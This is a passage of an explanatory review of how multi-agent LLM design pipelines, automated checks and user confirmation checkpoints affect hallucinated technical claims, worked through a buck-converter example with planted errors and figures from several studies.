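# Multi-agent LLM pipelines, user confirmation and hallucination in technical design

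## What counts as hallucination in a design task, and what the pipeline is meant to do

A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns to write text from a large amount of existing text. Engineers now use LLMs for some technical design work, such as choosing components, calculating values and drafting specifications. Some design tools divide this work among several agents. An *agent* is an LLM with a role, a set of instructions and often tools, such as a calculator or a parts search, and its output is used by another step. In a *multi-agent pipeline*, several agents each do part of a task and pass their results on. Some pipelines also check the agents' output and stop after each stage until the user confirms it. One purpose of this arrangement is to reduce the number of invented or incorrect technical claims in the finished design.

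There is now little doubt that today's models can design at least some hardware. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports three working electronic devices that the two models designed from scratch in prerelease testing. But a working device is evidence about the last version of a design. It does not show how many wrong claims the earlier versions contained, or who or what removed them.

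*Hallucination* has no single meaning in this literature. Joseph (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, uses the word for output that seems convincing but has no basis in the context. Su, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Real Schematics*, describe "engineering hallucinations" in circuit design, which include wrong sizing calculations, fabricated part numbers and ignored voltage margins. A definition that covers both uses is a technical claim stated as fact that is invented, false or unsupported by the sources the system had.

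Under that definition, an agent that writes "no datasheet found, assuming 40 V, please verify" has not hallucinated, because it labelled the value as an assumption, as a careful engineer would, and did not present it as "stated as fact". A claim made "without support" can count as a hallucination even if it happens to be true, because nobody reading the design had any grounds for believing it.

### One converter, five planted errors

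To see how wrong claims differ, suppose a user asks for a buck converter, a circuit that steps a voltage down. The input can be anywhere from 24 to 36 V, the output is 12 V at 2 A, the switching frequency is 300 kHz, and the ripple current is 0.6 A. The voltages and load match a case that Su and colleagues worked through. The switching frequency, the ripple current and the five errors below are invented for illustration.

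A buck converter connects its input to an inductor for part of each switching cycle and disconnects it for the rest. The inductor current rises while the switch is on and falls while it is off, and the size of that rise is the ripple current. Suppose the pipeline returns a complete design with a parts list, calculations and a page of documentation, and five claims in it are wrong.

The parts list contains a transistor whose part number does not exist. The number has a real manufacturer's prefix and a believable suffix, so it looks like the others on the list. This is an *invented part or standard*, a category that also includes made-up clauses in safety standards. A catalogue search quickly exposes the false part number, but only if a person or program runs it.

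The controller chip is real, but its maximum input voltage is below 36 V, so the design uses a *real part outside its ratings*. A catalogue search confirms that the chip exists but doesn't reveal that it is unsuitable for this circuit. The converter may run well on a workbench with a 24 V supply, then fail when the input rises. A chip rated for exactly 36 V would also be a poor choice, because engineers normally keep a margin between a part's limit and the stress on it, a practice called derating. Su and colleagues give the example of a 500 V transistor on a 500 V supply, which leaves no room for the voltage spikes that switching causes.

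The inductor is too small, because of a *wrong calculation*. While the switch is on, the voltage across the inductor is the input minus the output, and the on-time is the fraction V_out/V_in of one cycle. Those two facts give the standard sizing formula, which Su and colleagues also use:

$$L = \frac{V_{out}\,(V_{in} - V_{out})}{\Delta I \cdot f_s \cdot V_{in}}$$

Here ΔI is the ripple current and f_s is the switching frequency. The formula gives 33 µH for a 24 V input and 44 µH for a 36 V input. Ripple grows with input voltage, so the designer has to size the inductor for the top of the range, but the planted design uses the bottom. At 36 V, its 33 µH inductor lets the ripple reach 0.8 A, a third more than the brief allows. The arithmetic is correct, so a checker that repeats the calculation with the same 24 V will get the same answer and approve it.

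The documentation also states that the converter meets an electromagnetic emissions standard, meaning a legal or industry limit on the radio-frequency noise a product gives off. Nobody has tested this, and nobody could have, because the noise depends on the board layout, the filter and the enclosure, and the board hasn't been built yet. The statement is therefore an *unsupported claim of compliance*, though it may well prove true. Joseph names compliance claims, along with material properties, as the hallucinations likely to cause expensive mistakes in engineering. An error analysis in the same paper found a related problem, in which the system had a real standards document but an out-of-date edition. This accounted for 8% of the mistakes.

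Last, the requirements page lists a peak load of 3 A, which the user never mentioned. This is a *misreading of what the user wants*, or a misread requirement for short, and it can cause harm even if every later step is correct. The inductor current peaks at 3.3 A with a 3 A load, compared with 2.3 A with the 2 A load in the brief. An agent that relies on the 3 A figure will correctly choose a bigger inductor and a stronger switch, and the user will pay for both.

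Most wrong technical statements in a design document will fit one of these five kinds, but the kinds do not cover every fault. Su and colleagues, for example, also count broken wiring in the schematic, which is more a fault in the drawing than a claim about it.

### Why a misread requirement is different

Four of the planted errors can be checked without relying on the user, using evidence that exists or could be produced. A catalogue shows whether a transistor is for sale, a datasheet gives the controller's voltage limit, a calculation at the right input voltage gives the inductance, and a laboratory can measure emissions once a board exists.

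No check of this sort can show whether the load will ever draw 3 A. A datasheet can confirm that an inductor carries 3.3 A, and a simulation can confirm that the whole converter survives a 3 A load, but the actual load depends on what the user intends to connect. Unless the user has written that down somewhere the system can read, the only way to find out is to ask.

The agent may also have guessed well. Perhaps the converter will feed a motor that briefly draws 3 A at start-up, and the user forgot to mention it. The unsupported claim becomes a requirement if the user confirms it and is deleted if the user says no. The pipeline had to ask in either case, because more evidence about electronics would not have shown what the user needed.

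Software can at least keep such additions visible. The first stage of Su and colleagues' workflow sorts a request into mandatory constraints, engineering preferences and conditions the user left unspecified. In the example, peak load and the permitted ripple in the output voltage belong in the last group. However, sorting also requires interpreting the user's words, so it can go wrong in the same way. Later stages adjust the circuit but keep the user's requirements fixed, which is sensible when the requirements are right. If the 3 A has been wrongly included among the mandatory constraints, every later test will presumably check the design against it.

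There is little evidence on how common misread requirements are. In Joseph's error analysis, 12% of the hallucinations arose from queries without clearly defined specifications, but that system ran on much older models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, a current model, solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests that the problem may not shrink as models get better at the technical part.

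### How often models guess

Better figures exist for plain factual recall. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, runs a benchmark that separates what a model knows from what it does when it doesn't know. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, the humanities, software, and science and engineering. The models get no documents or tools, and are told to answer only if confident because declining is better than a wrong answer. Another model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

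One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. An answer of 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as incorrect, while a reply that the model isn't certain without a reliable table counts as not attempted. Filling in a parts list poses the same problem, because the correct value is in a table somewhere but a wrong number looks just like it.

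From these grades comes the *hallucination rate*:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The rate is a share of the questions that the model failed to answer correctly, but it is easy to misquote as a share of all answers.

The leading models differed widely on this measure in late 2026. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for its successor Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, the setting that allows a model the most reasoning before it answers. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, also at maximum effort.

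The table converts some of these rates into shares of all questions. It also adds Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest accuracy and net score in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition of Artificial Analysis' test. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Missing entries were calculated from this formula and are marked "about".

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
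|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | about 2% | about 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | about 5% | about 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | about 17% | about 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% |

Fable 5.2 gives far more right answers than Gemini 4 Argon, which declines half the questions, but it also gives about six times as many wrong ones. GPT-6.2 Astra is missing from the table because it has no published accuracy figure. It ranks second to Fable 5.2 on accuracy, so it can get no more than about a fifth of all questions wrong, which is still a lot but far below 59%.

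The hallucination rate alone doesn't settle which of these models best suits a design pipeline. If a model leaves a blank in a parts list, someone has to look up the part, but a wrong entry may not be noticed until the board is finished. If later checks are good at finding wrong entries, the more knowledgeable model may be the better choice even though it guesses more. If the checks are poor, Argon's tendency to decline is very useful. A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' current list, at 8%. The rate also depends on the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high.

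The choice of test can affect the reported hallucination rate more than the choice of model. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% about two hours later, according to archived copies that Fortune (2026) compared. Artificial Analysis reports 50% for the same model. Different tests with different denominators can produce such a gap without anyone being wrong, so a hallucination rate means little unless readers know what it is a share of.

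The benchmark has limits as a forecast for the converter. Models answer without the datasheets and searches that a design agent would normally have, so real designs may contain far fewer wrong facts. However, the benchmark explicitly allows models to decline to answer. Design requests seldom do, and a parts list with an empty row looks unfinished, so models are probably more likely to guess when designing. The questions also resemble only some of the planted errors. They are similar to the invented transistor and the misremembered voltage limit, but have little to do with the choice of input voltage for the inductor and nothing to do with the 3 A load.

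### Agents, handovers and two kinds of checkpoint

In a pipeline for the converter, one agent might turn the brief into a list of requirements, another calculate the component values, a third choose parts and a fourth write the documentation. A *handover* is the point where one agent's output becomes another's input. Errors pass easily through handovers. Once the 3 A peak is listed in the same format as the 12 V and the 2 A, the calculating agent cannot tell which figures came from the user.

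Handovers are also natural places to check for errors. An *automated check* is a test that software or a model runs at a handover, with no person involved. It can be a simple program that looks up each part number in a distributor's catalogue, or a *reviewer agent*, an additional agent that looks for errors in another agent's output. The catalogue lookup is a form of *grounding*, which means tying a claim to outside evidence such as a datasheet, a parts database, a calculation or a simulation. A reviewer agent without such evidence can rely only on its training, which may have the same gap that produced the error.

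A *user confirmation checkpoint*, by contrast, is a point at which the pipeline stops until the user approves, corrects or rejects what it shows. Many papers call an automated check a "checkpoint" or a "gate" although no user is asked anything, and a diagram of such a system can look exactly like a diagram of one that waits for a person. A reader therefore has to check whether a person or software makes the decision. In Su and colleagues' workflow, for example, software decides at two points whether the design moves forward or goes back for repair. At one it checks whether every position in the circuit has a suitable real part, and at the other whether the simulated circuit meets its targets.

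A design between the two informs the user without waiting for a reply. Joseph's system flags claims that the software cannot verify and leaves the user to evaluate them in a report that accompanies the finished answer. By then the work is complete, and the user can ignore the flags. A true checkpoint would hold back the later steps until the user replied. This matters in practice for an error such as the 3 A load, because correcting it at the requirements stage changes one line, while correcting it at the end may change the inductor, the switch and the documentation.

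In principle, each part of the pipeline should catch a particular kind of error. A catalogue search should remove the invented transistor, and a comparison with the datasheet should remove the underrated controller. A calculation or simulation at 36 V should show that the inductor is too small. Requiring every compliance claim to cite a test report should remove the emissions sentence, and asking the user should correct the 3 A figure. It is less clear whether dividing the work among agents helps, because it creates more places to check for errors but also more places to lose information. Judging that requires a *single-agent baseline*, in which one agent does the same task.

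Most experiments test one or two parts of the pipeline. None seems to have isolated user confirmation in a multi-agent design pipeline and counted wrong claims as the outcome, so its effect has to be inferred from related work. The question for every study is which part of the pipeline removes which kind of error.

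## Dividing the design task among agents

One way to divide a design task is by *stage*, as the converter pipeline does with its requirements, calculation, parts and documentation agents. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026) also divide the work this way in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, where the task is to estimate how likely a structure is to fail. One agent turns the user's description into a specification, a second chooses a method, a third writes the code and a fourth explains the result. An ordinary program runs the code, so no language model produces the final numbers.

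Another way to divide the work is by *discipline*. One agent could handle the converter's electrical behaviour, another its temperature and another its emissions, all working on the same circuit. A pipeline can also divide the work by *artefact*, so that each agent produces one item, such as a schematic, a parts list or a module of a chip. *LLM-based Hardware Development with Hierarchical IRs and End-to-End Multi-Agent Workflow* (Yin, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow that generates and tests each module of a chip separately, then joins them.

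If the task is divided by stage, an early mistake reaches every later agent. If it is divided by discipline, the agents' proposals can conflict. For example, a higher switching frequency allows a smaller inductor but makes the switch run hotter, so the pipeline needs a rule for choosing between proposals. If each agent produces a different artefact, the artefacts may not fit together. When Yin and colleagues tested an earlier tool, ROME, on an image-matching chip, it got all four modules right but failed to connect them into a working design.

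The idea of organising agents like a human team goes back to two software-writing systems from 2023, MetaGPT and ChatDev. *PublicAgent* (Montazeri, Feng and Sha, 2025) describes MetaGPT's agents as having jobs such as architect, engineer and tester. Reducing hallucinations was part of the appeal from the start. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) credits MetaGPT with workflows that mitigate "hallucination cascades", in which one agent builds on something another has made up. At the time, however, the alternative was a single agent running on a much weaker model than today's.

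### What each agent receives

An agent may overlook the relevant part of a project's full history, while a short summary is easier to use but may leave something out. Jeon and colleagues use a fixed form for each handover, which they call a data contract. The contract for the problem specification has fields for the formula that defines failure and for every uncertain quantity, with its probability distribution, mean and standard deviation. The pipeline forwards an agent's output only if it satisfies the contract, so a missing variable is caught at the stage that lost it, whereas the same omission could go unnoticed in a page of prose.

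Units are another reason to use fields. In Jeon and colleagues' worked example, a user asks about a steel column whose stiffness is in megapascals and whose load is in kilonewtons, so the formula for the buckling load needs a factor of 1,000. With average values, the buckling load is about 1,830 kN, above the average load of 1,000 kN. Without the factor, the answer is 1.83 kN and the column seems certain to fail. This user happened to supply the factor, but a program could do the conversion if every value came with a unit.

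A field for the source of each value would help with hallucination more directly. For the converter, the handover to the parts agent might contain these rows:

| Quantity | Value | Unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output voltage | 12 | V | user's brief |
| Ripple current | 0.6 | A | user's brief |
| Inductance | 44 | µH | calculated at 36 V input |
| Peak load | 3 | A | none |

A simple program can stop the pipeline at the last row. If the requirements agent wrongly writes "user's brief" beside the 3 A, a program can catch the error by searching the brief for that figure.

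Yin and colleagues tested how much structured handovers contribute. Before writing circuit code, their pipeline produces two documents. An *architectural sketch* lists the modules and shows which ports connect to each other. An *operational specification* lists everything each module does, including what triggers each operation, what data arrive on which ports and what comes out. With both documents, the pipeline produced working versions of all seven test chips, which ranged from signal processors to a small general-purpose processor. Five of the seven worked without the sketch, when the pipeline generated each chip as a single module, and only two worked without the operational specification.

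A precise description of what each part should do therefore mattered more in this experiment than dividing the chip into parts. The experiment doesn't show that fields are better than equally complete prose, because the ablation removed both the fields and the information in them. The automated tests also rely on the operational specification for when to send inputs and read outputs, so removing it probably weakened the tests too.

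### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a design takes *n* steps, an agent gets each step wrong with probability *e*, and checks repair a share *r* of the errors. The chance that no error remains at the end is

$$P = \bigl(1 - e\,(1 - r)\bigr)^{n}$$

If each step is 99% reliable and nothing is checked, all 100 steps in a sequence succeed only 37% of the time. If checks repair 80% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance that all 100 steps succeed rises to 82%.

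The formula assumes that the steps are independent, that repairs cause no new errors and that any remaining error is fatal. In a real design, a wrong input voltage can lead to errors in the inductor, the peak current and the choice of switch. When errors cluster like this, more runs are error-free than the formula predicts for the same average error rate, but the runs with errors contain more of them. Not every error is fatal either; a wrong date on the cover page, for example, does no harm.

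Dividing the same 100 steps among ten agents does not by itself change the chance of an error-free result. Each agent completes its ten steps without error 90% of the time, and all ten agents do so 37% of the time, as before. If each of the nine handovers also introduces an error 1% of the time, the figure falls to 33%. Dividing the work helps only if it makes the steps easier or the errors easier to catch. Raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.5% would increase the chance of an error-free result to 61%, a useful gain but smaller than the one from the checks.

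*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took both approaches to an extreme. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The puzzle had 20 disks, so the shortest solution took 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone usually managed five or six disks and failed almost every time with more. Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate agent, which received only the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. The system collected answers for each move until one led by three votes, discarding any that were too long or badly formatted. It completed the puzzle without an error using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model.

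The mathematics explains why so few votes are enough. If each answer is right with probability *p*, there is one competing wrong answer, and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, then the chance of getting all *s* steps right is

$$P = \left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}$$

At 99% reliability per step, requiring a two-vote lead raises the chance of completing 100 steps correctly from 37% to 99%. For the full puzzle, with one wrong answer in a thousand, a two-vote lead gives a 35% chance of success, while a three-vote lead gives 99.9%. This works only if the agents don't keep making the same mistake on the same step.

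Most design work differs from this puzzle, in which the agents already had the correct strategy in their instructions, every move had a single right answer, and a short description of the disks contained everything the next agent needed. Dozens of inductors might suit the converter, so agents voting on a part number might never agree even if all their choices were good. Meyerson and colleagues also acknowledge that ordinary code can solve the puzzle, so a program should probably handle any design step as mechanical as moving a disk.

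### What improved in a structural-engineering pipeline

*A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of dividing an engineering task among agents. Its pipeline reads a written description of a building frame and produces a script for OpenSeesPy, a program that calculates how structures respond to loads. The test set has 20 frames, each with three or five bays (the spaces between neighbouring lines of columns) and one to five storeys in each bay. The team ran each problem ten times.

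Their earlier pipeline passed the work through five agents in sequence. Its accuracy averaged 91% but fell to 60% on some frames. The new pipeline was run ten times on each of 20 frames. It was correct every time on 18 of them and nine times on each of the other two, for 198 correct runs out of 200.

In the new version, a problem analysis agent extracts the dimensions, supports, materials and loads into named fields. A planning agent then lists the construction steps, bay by bay and from the bottom storey up, and assigns each step one of five types. Experts wrote a set of rules for each type. For the first storey of the first bay, for example, the rules require four nodes (the points where members meet), two columns and one girder. Two agents work in parallel, one on the nodes and the other on the columns and girders. Another agent assigns the loads, and two more turn the result into code.

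The pipeline has two automated checks, which Geng and colleagues call checkpoints. One compares the numbers of bays and storeys in the plan with those that the problem analysis agent extracted. The other looks for duplicate nodes or members, members whose ends match no node, and nodes that no member uses. If a check fails, the pipeline runs the responsible agents again, up to five times. These checks are good at finding disagreements between agents, but they cannot find a storey height that the problem analysis agent misread, because both geometry agents build on the same wrong number.

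The language models, expert rules and checks changed along with the division of work, so any of these changes could have contributed to the rise from 91% to 99%. The old pipeline ran entirely on Llama-3.3 70B, while the new one uses GPT-OSS 120B for planning and geometry and a version of Llama-3.3 70B for loads and code.

To separate some of these effects, Geng and colleagues also ran every agent in the new pipeline on a single model, trying three models in turn. Accuracy fell to 90% with GPT-OSS, 79% with Llama and 69% with Qwen-3 235B. The old pipeline had scored 91% on almost the same Llama model, so the new rules, checks and division of tasks did not improve on the old design by themselves, and with Llama they did considerably worse. The team may have tuned its instructions to the mixture of models, which would put any single model at a disadvantage.

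The experiment does show a benefit from assigning different models to different jobs. GPT-OSS planned well but made mistakes when translating finished geometry into code, such as adding a duplicate member. Llama translated well but repeated construction steps and miscalculated floor heights. Using each model for the job it did better cut the failure rate to 1%, from 10% with GPT-OSS alone. Dividing the work made this possible, since a single agent would normally run on one model throughout.

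Geng and colleagues did not test a single agent with the same rules and checks. They asked two general-purpose models to write the scripts directly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 37% and GPT-4o 0%. Both models are old and neither had the experts' rules, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether using more agents helps. The frames are also simple, with no diagonal bracing and only static loads.

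### Valid files and correct content

In *Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared their system, RADIANT, with a single-agent baseline and ran each version ten times. RADIANT starts from a carefully written list of requirements, here for an underwater vehicle. It extracts the main concepts, defines a small modelling language for the vehicle, and writes code that builds a model in that language. It then produces a state machine, which is a diagram of the safety controller's modes and the conditions for switching between them.

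The baseline makes one model call for each of these four products. The multi-agent version adds agents that check each product, record which requirement each part came from and repair failures. In two of the stages, another agent tidies the result. Because both versions divide the work by stage, the experiment measures the effect of adding agents within each stage, which also uses more computing.

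The table lists the single-agent result first and the multi-agent result second. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a product omits something in the experts' reference version or adds something that isn't in it.

| Measure | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3-max | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language definition has valid syntax | 50% → 100% | 0% → 80% | 100% → 100% |
| Code builds a valid model | 0 → 10 of 10 | 0 → 4 of 10 | 0 → 0 of 10 |
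| Concepts (F1) | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.84 → 0.80 | 0.89 → 0.88 |
| Classes in the language (F1) | 0.93 → 0.91 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.92 → 0.86 |
| Structure of the state machine (F1) | 0.97 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.98 | 0.97 → 0.97 |

The extra agents reliably improved formal validity wherever there was room to improve it. All of Qwen's single-agent language definitions failed because they lacked a compulsory declaration at the top, a fault that software can easily detect and a repair agent can easily correct. Working code was harder to produce. DeepSeek went from no successes to ten, Qwen's four successes could be due to chance, and Claude's code never built a valid model in either version.

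The content improved less consistently. DeepSeek's concepts and state machine got better. Wei and colleagues write that every difference for this model favours using several agents, but their figures include a small drop for classes, from 0.93 to 0.91, which could be chance. Qwen's state machine got slightly worse. Claude's classes got clearly worse, which Wei and colleagues attribute to checking and tidying agents that added too much.

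For hallucination, the decline in Claude's classes is more worrying than a missing declaration, because a parser, the program that reads the file, rejects a file without the declaration, whereas an unnecessary class can pass every syntax check and look like part of the specification. The effects were small, and Wei and colleagues made fifteen comparisons without adjusting for multiple testing. They treat the weaker results, including DeepSeek's gain on concepts, as only indicative.

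### One agent with the same budget

Several agents usually generate more text than one, and a model that does more reasoning often gives better answers. A fair comparison therefore gives the single agent an equal budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared one agent with five multi-agent arrangements on questions that require linking several facts. Each had the same number of thinking tokens, which are the pieces of text a model uses for intermediate reasoning. The single agent was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too little for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 37.6% for a sequence of agents and 38.0% for a debate.

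Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. With a budget of 500 tokens, it answered 66% of one set of questions correctly as a sequence of agents and 60% as a single agent. But Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's budget control was unreliable, and that several calls produced more visible reasoning than one call with the same nominal budget.

Their theoretical argument concerns handovers. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything a single agent can see, and *M* a message that another agent writes from *C*. By a standard result in information theory, the data processing inequality,

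$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. In principle, then, an agent with the full context can always do at least as well as one that sees only the message.

This guarantee depends on the single agent using its context perfectly, and real models often overlook information in long or noisy documents. Tran and Kiela expect several agents to do as well as a single agent then, because a good summary can be more useful than a long text that the model processes poorly. The inequality also covers only messages derived from what the single agent already has. An agent that looks up a datasheet adds new information, although a single agent with the same search tool could do the same.

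Kim and colleagues tested agents that use tools over many steps, comparing a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 configurations of model, task and arrangement. They matched the maximum number of steps, which is a looser control than matching tokens. The effect of using a team depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, a relative gain of 81%. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%.

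The records of individual runs suggest why. In the financial task, a team of agents could search different kinds of sources in parallel, while a single agent searched them one after another and covered none in depth. In one of the Minecraft tasks, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the blocks and made the item in three turns. A team assigned looking up the recipe and checking the inventory to separate agents, although the lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The extra messages used up the budget.

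Kim and colleagues also found that additional agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. However, on a set of office tasks, one kind of team outperformed a single agent that already had a 63% success rate. The strongest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old. Current models would succeed more often on their own, so if the pattern still holds, teams will help with fewer of these tasks.

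Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and agents with a coordinator 4.4 times. These figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent.

When Yin and colleagues had models design chips, a pipeline did better than a single model with a larger budget. The pipeline needed at most 22 calls and $1.22 per chip. GPT-5.4 working directly was given at least 25 calls and $1.30, and it produced one working chip out of seven when it made repeated attempts and two when it repaired its first attempt. Unlike Tran and Kiela's questions, a chip consists of modules that a simulator can test one at a time, so the pipeline could find and repair a fault before building on it.

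Multi-agent systems don't always use more tokens than single agents. In *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications*, Liu, Abulawi and colleagues (2025) had a multi-agent system and a single agent each build a model to predict when the cooling of nuclear fuel will fail. Over ten trials each, their accuracy was almost identical, and seven multi-agent runs and six single-agent runs finished without an error along the way. The multi-agent system used 11,287 tokens on average and the single agent 35,311, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the single agent's repeated cycles of reasoning. In Kim and colleagues' study, by contrast, coordination overhead ranged from 58% for independent agents to 515% for the most connected team. Geng and colleagues' pipeline used about 22,000 to 37,000 tokens for a frame, which cost roughly two cents, so the price may matter less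 than the delay.

Most of these studies count correct answers or working designs rather than wrong claims. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to counting wrong claims. It tests systems that predict which files in a software project implement a given requirement. With one agent reading the whole project, an average of 82% of the predicted links were wrong, compared with about 76% when agents debated the links. But the debate also found fewer of the true links, 71% instead of 81%, so a team that makes fewer false claims may just be making fewer claims overall.

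### When to divide the work

A single strong agent with the same tools and automated checks as a team is a sensible starting point, especially where each choice limits the next. In the converter, the switching frequency, ripple current, inductance and peak current are all part of one short calculation, so giving each quantity its own agent would repeat the mistake of the Minecraft teams.

Finding parts is a better candidate for division. The controller, the transistor and the inductor each have their own datasheets, and an agent looking for an inductor has little use for the controller's long one. The searches can run in parallel, and each can end with a catalogue lookup and a check of the part's ratings. The agents still need a shared table of requirements, because changing the controller may change the switching frequency and therefore the inductor.

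Division also makes sense when different models are good at different jobs, as in Geng and colleagues' pipeline, but the best arrangement may change when the models do. Montazeri and colleagues built a system that answers questions from public data, with separate agents for clarifying the question, finding data, analysing them and writing the report. Including the analysis agent gave a better result between 42% and 96% of the time, depending on the language model. Anyone who replaces the model in a pipeline should therefore rerun the single-agent baseline.

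## Having agents check one another's output

A pipeline can check a claim at the first handover after an agent makes it, at the end of the design, or at both points. The undersized inductor in the converter example shows how much the timing can matter.

### How a wrong value hides

With the 33 µH inductor, the ripple current can reach 0.8 A at a 36 V input, which exceeds the brief's limit of 0.6 A. A single calculation would expose the mistake when the calculating agent hands over its work.

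Suppose nobody does that calculation, and the next agent chooses the output capacitor, which smooths the voltage that the load receives. For an ideal capacitor of capacitance C, the ripple in the output voltage is

$$\Delta V = \frac{\Delta I}{8 f_s C}$$

If the user allows 50 mV of ripple and the agent uses the 0.6 A ripple current from the brief, the formula gives a 5 µF capacitor. The agent's arithmetic is correct, but the real ripple current at 36 V is 0.8 A, so the output ripple is 67 mV. The design now has two wrong components, and a reviewer that repeats only the capacitor calculation will approve it.

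The documentation agent then writes that the output ripple stays below 50 mV across the whole input range. That sentence doesn't include the inductance or input voltage the claim is based on, so a reader would have to redo much of the design to trace the mistake from the final document.

### Checks at every handover

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted errors in a pipeline and measured how many reached the end. Four agents answered 140 questions about company accounts. A researcher extracted figures from official filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into prose, and a reviewer checked the prose for internal consistency. Each agent saw only the previous agent's text. After the researcher finished, a program altered 346 figures, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. The inductor value was 25% too low,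 an error that would fall within the first range.

The pipeline ran with no checks, with one check at the end, and with a check at each of the three handovers. The *survival rate* is the share of wrong claims entering a pipeline that remain in its final output.

| Measure | No checks | Check at the end | Check at every handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival rate | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
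| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. However, timing was not the only difference, since the end check could only flag errors, while each handover check passed a correction to the next agent. In a fairer comparison, the end check would have sent flagged reports back for correction. Because it did not change the report, its 2.3-point advantage over no checks is presumably due to chance.

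The same reasoning casts doubt on the reported loss of quality. The evaluator judged internal consistency without knowing the true figures, and it gave 4.16 and 4.44 to two pipelines whose reports should have been equally good. That gap of 0.28 is larger than the gap of 0.23 between the unchecked pipeline and the one with handover checks, which scored lower. Singh and Pawar report a drop of 0.51 relative to the end check, but this may be mostly noise. Some of the loss was real, though, because in 87 of the 266 errors the checks caught, a later agent left out the wrong figure without putting in the right one.

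The checks also had the advantage of being simple programs that compared each number with reference values, which few design pipelines could do. A datasheet can supply such a value for a chip's voltage limit, but no database lists the right inductance for this particular converter.

Models without reference values found fewer errors. When Singh and Pawar showed five models the first agent's text, GPT-4o found 72.0% of the altered figures and the best model, Qwen3.5-397B, found 87.0%. Wrong percentages were easier to spot than wrong dollar amounts, because a large shift in a percentage often looks absurd, while a big company's costs still look plausible when raised by 13%. Today's models are stronger and would probably find more errors, but an inductance of 33 µH looks plausible too, and a reviewer that doesn't know the input range can't tell from general knowledge that it is wrong.

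Errors became harder to detect as the text passed from one agent to the next. GPT-4o found 72.0% of them after the first agent and 50.9% after the last, while the share found by a number-matching program fell from 91.9% to 67.1%. Part of this decline may have occurred because some altered figures were dropped from the text. In the run without checks, about 39% of them were missing from the final report although nothing had corrected them, presumably because the writer had only 300 to 500 words.

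Omission also makes the survival rate look better than it should, because that measure counts only the altered figure. A growth rate calculated from that figure can stay in the report after the figure is omitted. In the converter, the inductor error would count as removed once the documentation omitted the inductance, even though the capacitor was still too small.

### Why the later checks added so little

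The first check caught 75.4% of the 346 errors, the second 51.7% and the third 10.7%. Singh and Pawar treat the remainder at each handover as the chance that an error escapes, and multiply:

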